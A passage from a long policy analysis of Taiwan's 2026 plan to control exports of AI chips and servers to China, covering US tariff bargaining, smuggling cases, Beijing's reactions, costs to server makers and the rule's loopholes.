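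The tariff part of the deal also lost its legal basis later in February, when the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that the ART was meant to limit. The US government began replacing them in March under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. An investigation into forced labour led to a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese goods from 24 July. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) described this tariff as provisional.

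On 25 November the office of the US Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff for Taiwan after a second investigation, which covered industrial overcapacity. Japan, South Korea and the European Union would pay the same rate, while Malaysia would pay 18% and Vietnam 35%, both on top of ordinary duties, according to 謝 (2026), in *台灣建議稅率為15%不疊加 鄭麗君：與美國FTA締約國立足點相同*. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, hearings start on 25 January, and Cheng expected a final decision in January or February.

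Until then, Washington can still raise the rate. The November proposal includes an alternative rate of 25% for Taiwan if consultations prove unsatisfactory, according to 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026). The cabinet said it was confident of keeping the 15% rate. That rate covers only a little over a fifth of Taiwan's exports to the United States, mostly farm goods and the products of older industries.

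Semiconductors, computers and related products make up more than 70% of those exports. They come under a different law, Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The United States had not yet set its broader tariffs on semiconductors and products made with them, and Taiwan had secured only a promise of the most favourable treatment, in an investment memorandum signed in January. That promise matters far more to the island's largest companies than the 15% rate.

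Article 5.4 of the ART links these tariffs to export controls. When the United States considers exceptions to tariffs for Taiwan, it "will take into account the implementation of this Section", which includes the commitments on chips. The United States may also consider Taiwan's cooperation when it administers its own export controls, so cooperating might make American licences easier for Taiwanese companies to get. The ART does not prevent the United States from imposing further tariffs for security reasons. Taiwan could therefore lose a lot by ignoring Article 5.2, even though the article does not yet bind it.

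On 4 June, only days before Bloomberg reported the chip plan, Taiwan's cabinet announced a review system to restrict imports linked to forced labour. The announcement followed a US proposal for additional tariffs over the issue, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to restrict forced labor-linked imports after U.S. tariff proposal* (2026), and the timing leaves little doubt that the tariff proposal prompted it. The chip plan has a longer history, because Washington had complained about Huawei for years and smuggling had become a problem for Taiwan itself.

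### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because Grunewald and Fist had to rely largely on press reports and known deals, then allow for undetected sales.

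In July 2025, the Financial Times published a narrower estimate based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months. Chinese sellers were then asking around $500,000 for a server with eight of the newer chips. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. If the trade continued at that rate, the total would be 64,000 chips a year, below the median for 2024 but well within the range.

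Neither estimate gives Taiwan's share. If the 74 servers in the Keelung case held the usual eight chips each, about 590 chips reached China that way, less than half a percent of the 2024 median. Either investigators in Taiwan have found only a small part of the trade there, or most smuggled chips take other routes. If most take other routes, that would weaken the practical case for a Taiwanese rule, though many of those chips are made in Taiwan.

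In March 2026, in the largest American case that involves Taiwan, federal prosecutors in New York charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with the general manager of the company's Taiwan office and a broker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

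According to the indictment, workers often assembled the servers in the United States. Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors checking that the real ones were still there.

The general manager of the Taiwan office was still at large when US prosecutors announced the charges, and Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States. If Taiwan had controlled exports of AI servers to China, Taiwanese prosecutors could have considered their own export case, though they would have had to show that the servers were bound for China when they left Taiwan.

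Suspicions about Super Micro led Taiwanese legislators to call on 17 June for tighter controls, TechNews reported. By then, prosecutors in Keelung had detained their first suspects. Taiwan's government thus faced pressure over smuggling from its own legislators and courts as well as from Washington.

### The scandal at Nvidia

Public attention to smuggling grew again in late 2026 because of an investigation involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 November the company's board began investigating his relationship with Alice Huang, according to the newsletter Second Order by TKN (*Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, 2026). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. The board is also examining whether anyone broke export control rules.

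US intelligence believes that Alice Huang is a Chinese spy, according to *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. Beijing denies it. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he did not believe it and did not think he had given her sensitive information. He had resigned over the matter, but the board reinstated him within days. Senators asked him about the reinstatement and the diverted chips.

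Huang acknowledged the smuggling but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it expected to divert them. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer to oversee its export controls until November.

The next day Nvidia told the US stock market regulator that it would file its quarterly report late. Its review of shipments in Taiwan also covers how they might affect its accounts (ABC News, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report*, 2026). After reports that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause shipments, Asus and Compal told the stock exchange that their operations were normal (Stan, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*, 2026).

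The scandal prompted MOEA's statement of 6 December, but it was not the origin of the plan, because the board started its investigation five months after Bloomberg's first report and nearly four weeks after Kung's interview. The scandal may still speed up the rule. If Nvidia finds that controlled servers went from Taiwan to China, Taiwanese officials will have to explain why exporting them was not a crime under Taiwanese law.

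### Taiwan's own security

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The American argument for chip controls is that AI gives the Chinese military an advantage, and Taiwan is where China would be most likely to use it. Lai's government accepted part of this reasoning in June 2025, when it concluded that Huawei was helping the Chinese military and put the company on its entity list.

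Taiwanese officials have said less about the military use of AI servers. MOEA's December statement cites the ART, the Foreign Trade Act and illegal transshipment. After the signing in February, the government said it aimed to keep Taiwanese technology out of weapons of mass destruction, according to a summary by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO in *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties*. The ministry also wanted to protect companies from international sanctions, which is in Taiwan's interest largely because the United States can punish those companies.

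The government has been much more active against the theft of chip technology. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing confidential data from TSMC, the Taipei Times reported. The sentence is twice the maximum for an illegal export under Article 27. Prosecutors brought the case under the National Security Act, which gives special protection to technologies the government considers vital to the country.

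Tokyo Electron is a Japanese company that makes chipmaking equipment, so this was not a case of Chinese espionage. In November 2025 prosecutors also searched the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking trade secrets to Intel, an American chipmaker in which the US government had bought a stake of about 10% three months earlier. Taiwanese authorities evidently pursue such cases even when they might annoy Washington.

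Both cases are good evidence that Taiwan protects its chip industry for its own reasons, but weaker evidence that it wanted a rule on AI servers. A stolen manufacturing process can help a rival catch up with TSMC, while a server sold to China reveals little about how TSMC made the chips and earns money for Taiwanese companies. Taiwan's older controls fit the same pattern, since the criminal penalty for exports to China covers chipmaking machines but not chips.

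### Reasons for caution

By common estimates, the chip industry makes up 15 to 20% of Taiwan's GDP, and TSMC accounts for roughly two-fifths of the main stock index. The AI boom has made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. In July 2026 the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forecast that the economy would grow by 10.38% that year, an unusually high rate for a rich country. Leaders in Taipei have been uncomfortable about restricting the industry behind this growth, according to the Taipei Times.

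The market is also sensitive to bad news about exports. On 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining shipments, Taiwan's main index fell by 5.1%, Stan reported. Some of that drop probably had other causes, because American technology shares had fallen sharply the previous Friday. Still, the drop gives officials a reason to word any announcement about chip controls carefully.

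However, much of the boom depends on American customers. The US trade deficit with Taiwan rose to $126.9 billion in the first 11 months of 2025, from $73.7 billion in all of 2024, and Reuters attributed the increase largely to imports of advanced AI chips. American rules already block most sales of such chips to China. Taiwan therefore risks more by damaging its access to the American market than by giving up sales that its larger companies already avoid. That could change if Beijing retaliated against other trade.

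Taiwan has made one recent attempt to use chip exports in a political dispute. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had pressed Taiwan to move its de facto embassy out of the capital, Pretoria, and had begun to treat it as a mere trade office. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that exports of 47 kinds of chip products to South Africa would need permission. It suspended the measure two days later, after South Africa asked for talks.

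Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon, but that was hard to reconcile with the measure. The AI chip plan is easier for the government to justify, because it can present the plan as a way to stop diversion under rules that other countries also apply. It can also say it is keeping a promise, which makes the rule look less like a Taiwanese attack on China.

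The South African episode also showed that the trade administration could announce chip restrictions quickly. If the AI chip plan has taken more than six months, the delay probably comes from negotiations and political risk more than from legal obstacles. Controls on China would affect far more trade, and China has many more ways to retaliate than South Africa does.

### American pressure or Taiwan's own interest

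American pressure better explains the timing and design of the plan. The United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022, and Taiwanese officials knew of the gap in their own law, but Kung confirmed a plan to close it only after Taiwan had made commitments under a tariff deal. The plan closely matches those commitments, and Kung named them as the reason. Beijing says the ruling party is promoting economic separation for the sake of independence (*Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*, carried by Taiwan Sun), but that does not explain why Lai's government would have waited until 2026.

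Taiwan's own interest helps to explain why the government agreed so readily. The plan would give prosecutors an offence they lack and protect Taiwanese companies from being drawn into American cases. DPP legislators and civic groups want controls at least as strict as those the ministry has described. Kung confirmed the plan eight months after the Supreme Court ruled, even though the government could have used that decision, or the fact that the ART has not been ratified, as an excuse to drop it. This suggests that the government sees some benefit in the rule.

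That persistence does not settle the question, because the threat of tariffs has also persisted. The next few months could provide better evidence. If the ministry published a draft rule shortly before Washington's final tariff decision, bargaining would be the likely explanation. If it went ahead after that decision, or after the legislature had rejected the ART, Taiwan's own interest would look more important.

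The ministry's treatment of the H200 sales that Washington now allows would be another test of Taipei's motives. If Taiwan only wanted to satisfy the United States, it would have little reason to block them. If it refused permits because of the danger from the Chinese military, it would be applying a stricter standard than the United States does and risking a dispute with Washington.

Enforcement would be better evidence of Taipei's own commitment than a published control list, because a government can publish a list to please a trading partner and then do little with it. Hiring customs inspectors, opening cases without an American tip and prosecuting large Taiwanese companies would cost money and lose the government political support. Neither government has published the records of the trade talks, which would be the most direct evidence because they would show whether Taipei or Washington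 first proposed criminal penalties for AI chip exports.

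## How Beijing responded

Beijing criticised the AI chip plan several times in 2026 but had not announced any countermeasures by 6 December. The Taiwan Affairs Office, the part of China's cabinet that deals with Taiwan, made the first official comment on 17 June, eight days after Bloomberg's story.

### The statement of 17 June

Asked about the plan at a regular briefing, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for the office, said that "if the reports were true", they would show that Taiwan's ruling DPP was recklessly pushing for economic decoupling to win American support for independence. According to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026), Chen also said that using the law to disrupt supply chains across the Taiwan Strait would violate market principles and cause Taiwan to lose its industrial advantages. He added that China was making breakthroughs in chips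 and AI, and that Taiwanese companies were welcome to invest there.

Chen's remarks were harsher in Chinese than in Xinhua's English version. In the text that China News Service published, he used 丧心病狂, which is closer to "deranged" than to Xinhua's "recklessly". The reporter had also asked a loaded question, citing opinion in Taiwan that President Lai was offering the United States a 投名状, the deed by which a new member of an outlaw band proves his loyalty.

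Neither version contains a threat. Chen did promise firm countermeasures at the same briefing, but over an online platform that Taiwan's government was using to solicit intelligence from China (Li, 2026, *Mainland slams DPP's intel platform, vows countermeasures*).

### What state media had already said

A week before Chen spoke, the Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published a much more dramatic account. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) is commentary and does not commit the government to anything. Its main source, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, predicted "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry. The article also cites an expert who warned that a "high-tech island" could become a "hollowed-out island", and unnamed observers who believe that Washington ultimately wants to drain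 Taiwan of its chip industry.

Chen did not mention a catastrophe or an American plot, but his argument was otherwise much the same. It rests on four claims that can be partly checked.

### Courting Washington for independence

The first half of this claim is largely correct, since Kung himself cited commitments to the United States. Taiwan also depends on American weapons, so Lai's government has an interest in pleasing Washington.

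The second half of the charge is harder to support. In return for its promises, Taiwan negotiated lower tariffs and better treatment for its chips, which any exporting economy would want whatever its political status. It also had its own smuggling cases to deal with. Beijing tends to treat any closer tie between Taipei and Washington as a step towards independence. By that definition, the charge is true of almost any agreement the two could sign, so it is little help in judging this one.

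On 15 July another spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, Zhu Fenglian, accused the DPP of cutting economic ties but cited Chinese customs data showing that trade across the Strait was growing. It rose 25.3% in the first half of 2026, to about $185 billion, Xinhua reported. China's imports from Taiwan accounted for $133 billion of that, up 22.5% from a year earlier. Zhu took this as proof that the two economies were growing together in spite of the DPP. The DPP could still want to decouple, but one narrow rule on AI hardware would have little effect on trade growing this fast.

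### Market principles

Export controls do interfere with the market, since they stop willing sellers from supplying willing buyers. Governments usually defend them on security grounds. China and Taiwan both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules contain an exception for essential security interests. The Global Times does not quote Li Yong, a WTO researcher, naming any WTO rule that the plan would break.

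China also uses export controls freely. In February 2026, its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese entities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control order including 20 Japanese entities*. In June, it added 10 American entities to its export control list. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, according to China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Taiwan's trade administration gives nearly the same reason for its own entity list. China then added 14 entities from the European Union, according to the law firm CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

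Beijing would have a stronger case if it objected to the breadth of Taiwan's proposed rule, because China's own listings name particular buyers. But American law already blocks most of the sales the rule would cover.

### A hollowed-out industry

To support this claim, the Global Times cites one figure, the 7% of TSMC's revenue that came from customers in mainland China in the first quarter of 2026. That figure is a poor guide to what the rule would cost. TSMC sorts revenue mainly by where its customers have their headquarters, so chips it makes for Nvidia count as American business even if they end up in China. The 7% should also come mostly from chips too weak to fall under the American limits, because TSMC would otherwise have needed a licence to supply them. If Taiwan copied those limits, most of this business would continue.

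Zhu made a stronger version of the argument on 2 December, when a reporter asked about TSMC's reported interest in a $22.6 billion chip plant in Texas. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, Zhu called the transfer of advanced production an inevitable step in the hollowing-out of Taiwan's chip industry and accused the DPP of serving as a cash machine for American manufacturing. People in Taiwan also ask whether TSMC's American plants will weaken the island. That is a fair question about investment, but the export rule would give TSMC hardly any reason to move a factory, since the same chips would face American controls wherever it made them.

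Taiwan's rule could cause damage over time by forcing Chinese companies that cannot buy Taiwanese-made chips to order from Chinese factories, which would then have more money to improve. American controls already have this effect, and Taiwan's rule would add to it only to the extent that it stopped chips that still get through.

### China's own chips

Chinese officials often say that foreign restrictions cannot stop the country's progress, and Zhu repeated this on 4 November. In support, Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026) reported that China's AI computing power had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, 146% more than a year before. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second. If the figure refers to sixteen-bit arithmetic, the usual basis for such totals in China, it equals the computing power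 of about 2.6 million H200s.

The total does not show how much of this power comes from Chinese chips, and some may come from Nvidia processors, legal or smuggled. The middle estimate for smuggling in 2024 is 140,000 chips, which would be roughly 5% of the total if each chip were as fast as an H200. That estimate is very uncertain and covers a single year, but it suggests that closing the Taiwanese route would slow China only a little.

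In December 2025, the research firm IDC forecast that China would overtake Taiwan by 2029 as the world's largest provider of contract chipmaking, the Taipei Times reported. But China could lead in size without making the most advanced chips. Huawei and its rival Cambricon rely mostly on SMIC to make their AI chips, and SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

There are also signs that China still wants Taiwan's technology. In April 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau accused China of luring away Taiwanese chip engineers, according to Deutsche Welle. The bureau is not a neutral source, and the prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled servers are better evidence. They would have little reason to pay around $500,000 for an illegal machine if a Chinese one worked as well.

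The claim that China can do without Taiwanese-made AI chips also weakens the claim about hollowing out. If China could do without them, Taiwan would eventually lose those sales with or without an export rule.

### A milder protest than in 2025

Beijing reacted more strongly when Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list in June 2025. The Foreign Ministry said the DPP's subservience to the United States would only "harm and destroy" Taiwan. On 25 June, Zhu accused the DPP of helping Washington suppress Chinese companies and promised "forceful measures" to protect cross-Strait trade, according to Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for ‘selling out’ Taiwan amid US tariffs*. MLex's *China criticizes Taiwan for adding Huawei, SMIC to strategic export-control list* (2025) reported the same promise that day.

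Two weeks later, on 9 July, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese entities. The timing suggests retaliation, but most of the eight were defence suppliers, including the aircraft maker AIDC and the submarine builder CSBC, and Taiwan's main annual military exercise began the same day. The Global Times mentioned both the listing and the ban in its June 2026 article but did not call the ban a response to the listing.

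Kung's confirmation in October 2026 drew no comparable response from Beijing. On 4 November, two days after the legislature's hearing, Zhu was asked about recent statements by Taiwanese officials. The plan was official by then, so Zhu did not need to qualify the answer with "if", as Chen had. Zhu said that the plan would obstruct normal business and urged companies on both sides to cooperate more closely, but did not mention countermeasures.

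Beijing responded more harshly to Washington two weeks later, after BIS published its November rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Sputnik reported. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to Phoenix TV. The ministry and Guo both spoke on 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, so a wish for calm before the summit does not explain Beijing's milder response to Taipei.

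| Date | Occasion | Did officials threaten measures? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC | Yes |
| 17 June 2026 | Report of the AI chip plan | No |
| 17 June 2026 | Taiwan's intelligence platform | Yes |
| 4 November 2026 | Taiwanese officials' statements on the plan | No |
| 17 November 2026 | New American chip rule | Yes, against the United States |

The ministry in Taipei issued its December statement on Sunday 6 December, four days after Zhu's briefing. The Taiwan Affairs Office usually holds briefings on Wednesdays, so it had no regular occasion to respond that day.

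Beijing most likely held back because the AI chip plan gave it nothing concrete to retaliate against. The plan had no product list or starting date, and it concerned goods that most law-abiding companies could not sell to China anyway. The 2025 listing, by contrast, took effect at once and covered everything Huawei bought from Taiwan. An analyst quoted by the Chinese site Taiwan.cn said more than 30 Taiwanese firms had supplied Huawei in the years before the listing, with sales worth tens of billions of New Taiwan dollars.

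### Listings, tariffs and their limits

If Taiwan adopts the rule, Beijing's simplest response would be to add more Taiwanese companies to its export control list. Chinese exporters may not supply listed companies with dual-use goods, and the June 2026 ban on the ten American entities took effect the day the ministry announced it. A server maker would probably have more to lose than a shipyard that already avoids Chinese parts for military reasons, though much would depend on which controlled materials the server maker buys from China and whether it can get them elsewhere.

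Beijing can also withdraw trade privileges. Under a 2010 agreement, it charged lower tariffs on several hundred Taiwanese products. After disputes with the DPP, it suspended the concessions on 12 of them in January 2024 and on another 134 that June. This hurt makers of petrochemicals, machinery and textiles but left chipmakers largely unaffected.

Retaliating against the chip trade would be costly for China. Chips and parts for computers and communications equipment make up more than 80% of what Taiwan sells there, according to 商傳媒, a Taiwanese business outlet, and Chinese factories put many of these parts into their own products. Punishing Taiwanese fruit growers or plastics companies would cost Beijing much less, but they have no influence over AI servers.

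### The April 2026 rules

China gave itself further powers in two decrees in April 2026. Decree 834 covers supply chain security, and Decree 835 covers foreign laws that apply outside their home countries. *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, concludes that the decrees mostly organise and selectively expand tools China had built since 2020. Many of those tools were rules issued by the commerce ministry alone. Decree 835 comes from the State Council, China's cabinet, which gives it a higher legal rank and makes it easier for several ministries to act together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

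Under Decree 835, officials first decide whether a foreign measure is "improper", based partly on whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates and whether the measure harms China. The government may then announce its finding. Article 6 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out such a measure or help to do so (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026). Chinese citizens and organisations that have to comply with the foreign measure can ask for an exemption.

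The Chinese government can put foreign companies and people who promote or take part in such measures on a "malicious entity list". It can then refuse them entry, deport them, cancel their right to work or live in China, freeze their assets there and restrict their dealings with Chinese companies, according to a briefing by the law firm Han Kun.

The decree does not fit Taiwan's plan well. It is aimed at a "foreign state", and Beijing insists that Taiwan is not one. A permit for goods leaving a Taiwanese port is also not an extraterritorial measure in the usual sense. The decree fits the FDPR much better, because Washington uses that rule to regulate sales between Taiwanese and Chinese companies.

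A Taiwanese company could still be caught between American and Chinese law. If a server maker's subsidiary in Kunshan canceled an order from Shanghai because of the FDPR, and Beijing had declared that rule improper, the subsidiary would have broken Chinese law. The customer could perhaps sue, since the decree provides for civil claims as well as official penalties. If the parent delivered the servers instead, it would risk losing its supply of Nvidia's chips.

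Taiwan's plan might give a Taiwanese company a safer excuse for refusing to ship AI chips to China, because the company could say that its own government forbade the shipment. But Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs has said it wants to align Taiwan's rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. Chinese officials could cite that statement and treat compliance with the Taiwanese rule as help in carrying out the American one.

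Beijing has used powers of this kind. After Decree 835 came out, the commerce ministry issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. The order was unrelated to Taiwan's chip plan.

Taiwanese staff in China are more exposed than their employers' headquarters because police there can stop them from leaving. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research told a seminar in Taipei that engineers posted to places such as Shanghai could face greater risks of law enforcement and of restrictions on leaving the country, 商傳媒 reported. Wu was warning about what conflicting laws might lead to, and the report doesn't mention any engineers whom China has detained or kept from leaving over chip controls.

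Beijing's next step may depend on Washington as much as on Taipei. The US-China trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and its critical minerals arrangements on 27 January. Harsh measures against Taiwanese server makers before then would also hurt the American companies that buy their servers, and could make the truce harder to extend.

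## What the rule would cost server makers and what it could miss

The rule itself would probably cost Taiwanese server makers few sales, because American law already blocks most exports of advanced AI servers to China. Unless Beijing retaliated, their new costs would come mainly from customer checks, paperwork and delays. Those costs would be much higher if the ministry also required permits for servers going to other countries.

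### Who builds the servers and where they go

Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble very large numbers of servers, mostly for American cloud companies. Gigabyte and Asustek also sell servers under their own brands, often to smaller data centre operators and resellers. A permit system would probably be harder on these two, because they have more customers to check and know less about how each will use the machines.

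Customs statistics group AI servers with other computers, so they do not show how many AI servers go to each country. Taiwan's total exports give only a rough picture. According to the finance ministry, the United States bought about 31% of Taiwan's exports in 2025, and China and Hong Kong together bought about 27%. The American share is growing while the Chinese share shrinks, 商傳媒 reports. Most of the chips that Taiwan still sells to China are probably too weak to fall under the American limits.

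Gigabyte, one of the server makers, gets 20 to 25% of its server business from Southeast Asia. The region has many legitimate buyers, but smugglers have also used it as a stopover, and Chinese companies rent computing power there.

### What permits would add

A company would have to check whether each server model was above Taiwan's threshold and, if so, go through the ministry's usual permit procedure. Careful exporters already do much of this. When the first Keelung suspects were detained in May, the trade administration told companies exporting AI servers to follow both Taiwan's controls and those of major foreign countries. It also said they must declare the final user truthfully and must not swap or relabel goods to get past inspectors, according to the Central News Agency.

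Companies also have to check buyers against both Taiwan's and Washington's entity lists, which do not match. Wang Tsai-yi's August report for the think tank DSET found that Taiwan had listed only 55.36% of the entities Washington added between 2018 and 2025, but 79.7% of those added since 2023, Focus Taiwan reported. Under the plan, a Taiwanese exporter that wants to obey both governments would still be unable to rely on Taiwan's list alone.

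The cost of waiting would depend on how often officials had doubts about a buyer. Suppose a company has 100 finished servers worth $400,000 each and pays 5% annual interest on the money it borrowed to build them. A three-day wait for an ordinary permit would cost it about $16,000 in interest. A disputed application that took the full ten weeks the official procedure allows would cost about $385,000, or 1% of the order's value. Contract manufacturers often earn only a few per cent on a server, so that delay would use up a good part of the profit.

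The ministry's choice of control list matters even more. A separate list for China would lead to few applications, because few companies can legally sell advanced servers there. The ministry's main list normally applies to every destination. If the ministry used that list, a company with 40 regular customers abroad might have to file about 80 applications a year, because an ordinary permit lasts six months. Three-year permits for companies with approved internal checks would reduce that number, but a large manufacturer can set up such checks more easily than a small trading firm.

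### How investors and companies reacted

Several events in 2026 affected Taiwanese technology shares and server orders, but only the first in this table was a response to Taiwan's own plan.

| Date | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Gigabyte's shares fell as much as 3.2% in early trading, and Asustek's 4.4% | Bloomberg's report on Taiwan's plan |
| Reported on 7 December | Gigabyte paused some server orders for Southeast Asia | The American licence requirement of November |
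| After 4 December | Asustek and Compal told the stock exchange that their operations were normal | Reports that Nvidia had asked server makers to pause shipments |
| 7 December | Taiwan's main share index fell by 5.1% | Nvidia's disclosure about its shipments, and probably the fall in American technology shares |

The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026) gives the June figures and notes that both companies fell further than the wider market. It also says the plan would press them to supervise their business more closely. Investors may have worried about the extra supervision, about sales to resellers whose servers end up in China, or about Chinese retaliation. Gigabyte and Asustek also sell graphics cards and other computer parts to Chinese consumers, so Beijing could hurt them without restricting the server trade. A few hours of share trading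 cannot show which worry mattered most.

Gigabyte's pause is better evidence of how a permit requirement can affect a server maker. The company was waiting for export licences and said overall demand had not weakened. The American rule has been binding since 19 November, although 商傳媒 calls it a draft. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were still assessing how the rule would affect their supply chains and delivery times. Pegatron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, expected its server business to keep growing in 2027.

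The American rule affects up to a quarter of Gigabyte's server business, in countries where the company could previously sell to most customers without a licence. A Taiwanese rule would cost a comparable amount only if Taipei also started requiring permits for Southeast Asia and was slow to grant them.

### Criticism in Taiwan and the ministry's answer

The day after Bloomberg's June story, the Global Times quoted two complaints from Taiwanese media. Industry insiders had told the United Daily News, a Taipei newspaper, that the ban was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs". The financial website cnyes warned that further restrictions on the Chinese market could affect the companies that assemble servers. The Global Times had an obvious interest in finding Taiwanese critics. Both points are still reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of the cost.

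Liu Meng-chun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research said at a seminar in Taipei that competition in the technology industry is shifting from tariffs to security rules and protectionism, and that companies will need to comply with these rules to enter a market. If Liu is right, some of the spending on checks would pay for itself by keeping the American market open to the companies that do them. That argument is more convincing for Foxconn, which depends on American customers, than for a small reseller in Taipei.

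In February 2026 the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, announced a bill that would require the legislature's approval before companies could export advanced chip technology, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports* (2026). The bill aimed to keep the know-how in Taiwan, and the party probably had TSMC's American factories in mind more than servers for China. The KMT would therefore find it awkward to oppose the chip plan as too much regulation, though it could still object to following Washington.

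The government has mostly answered by explaining the purpose of the controls. At the November hearing, the head of the trade administration said Taiwan was working with the United States to keep advanced chips and related equipment from reaching countries of concern, 許 reported. In December, the ministry promised to consider the practical needs of business, which came closer to addressing the companies' complaint.

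### Resale through third countries

The planned rule would cover a sale through Japan only if prosecutors could prove that the Taiwanese seller knew the server would go on to China.

Taiwan could not easily prosecute a reseller in Japan either. Its Criminal Code generally covers crimes that citizens commit abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and the export offence in the Foreign Trade Act has no minimum sentence. Taiwanese prosecutors therefore probably could not charge a citizen who ran a company in Osaka and arranged the resale entirely from there.

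They would have to rely on Japan. But by Wang's calculation, Japan's list of suspicious buyers has only about 7% of the entities on the American list, so a Japanese reseller could deal with many companies that the US has blacklisted but Japan has not. Japanese controls on the server itself might still apply.

At the November hearing, Hsueh Ching-wen, who teaches international trade at National Chengchi University, suggested technical cooperation with partner countries and saw no need for a formal international agreement. Japanese customs officers could, for example, tell their Taiwanese colleagues when a server from Taiwan was about to leave Japan. That could stop some shipments and would give Taiwanese prosecutors better evidence against sellers who had planned the detour.

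### Servers built outside Taiwan

Taiwanese companies also build AI servers abroad. Foxconn has large server factories in Mexico, and both Foxconn and Wistron have invested in production in Texas. If a Taiwanese company sold a server from a Mexican factory directly to a Chinese buyer, it would break American law but not the planned Taiwanese rule. The export offence would cover only goods leaving Taiwan, regardless of the manufacturer's nationality.

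Taiwan's power over goods in transit could help if the server passed through the island, as servers allegedly did in the New York case against Super Micro's co-founder. But customs officers would have to know its real destination.

If loose AI chips needed a permit for every destination, Taiwanese officials could also ask who would buy the finished servers before letting the chips go to a factory in Mexico. But the factory may not yet have a buyer for each server. The check would also miss a seller who decided to smuggle the servers only after assembling them, because the permit application would have been truthful.

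### False declarations

The planned offence would cover an exporter who labelled an AI server as an ordinary computer and shipped it directly to Shanghai without a permit, but it might not cover one who obtained a permit by lying.

The rule would be weakest when only the foreign buyer lied. Suppose a company in Jakarta tells Gigabyte that it needs 50 servers for a local data centre and shows convincing contracts. Gigabyte obtains any permit it needs and ships the servers, and the buyer sends them to China. Gigabyte is not guilty if it believed the story, and Taiwanese police cannot arrest the buyer in Jakarta. Taiwan could put the buyer on its entity list, but the people behind it could set up another company.

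Visiting the data centre after delivery would catch some of these buyers. Inspectors would have to open the machines or check serial numbers to avoid being fooled by dummy servers, as inspectors allegedly were in the New York case. They might also have to return later, because someone could move a genuine server after the first visit. Taiwanese officials would need the host country's permission for these visits.

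### Computing power for rent

The planned offence would not apply when a Chinese company rents time on a server in a foreign data centre, because only data cross the border. The Taiwanese company that supplied the data centre would not be guilty, even if it knew about the Chinese customer, unless the ministry added a separate rule on remote use.

The planned export rule would also not stop a Chinese company from renting an AI server in a Taiwanese data centre, although buying the same server from Taiwan would require an export permit.

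America's November rule partly closes this gap by limiting how much computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. It would take no more than about 40 B300 servers to reach the limit, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

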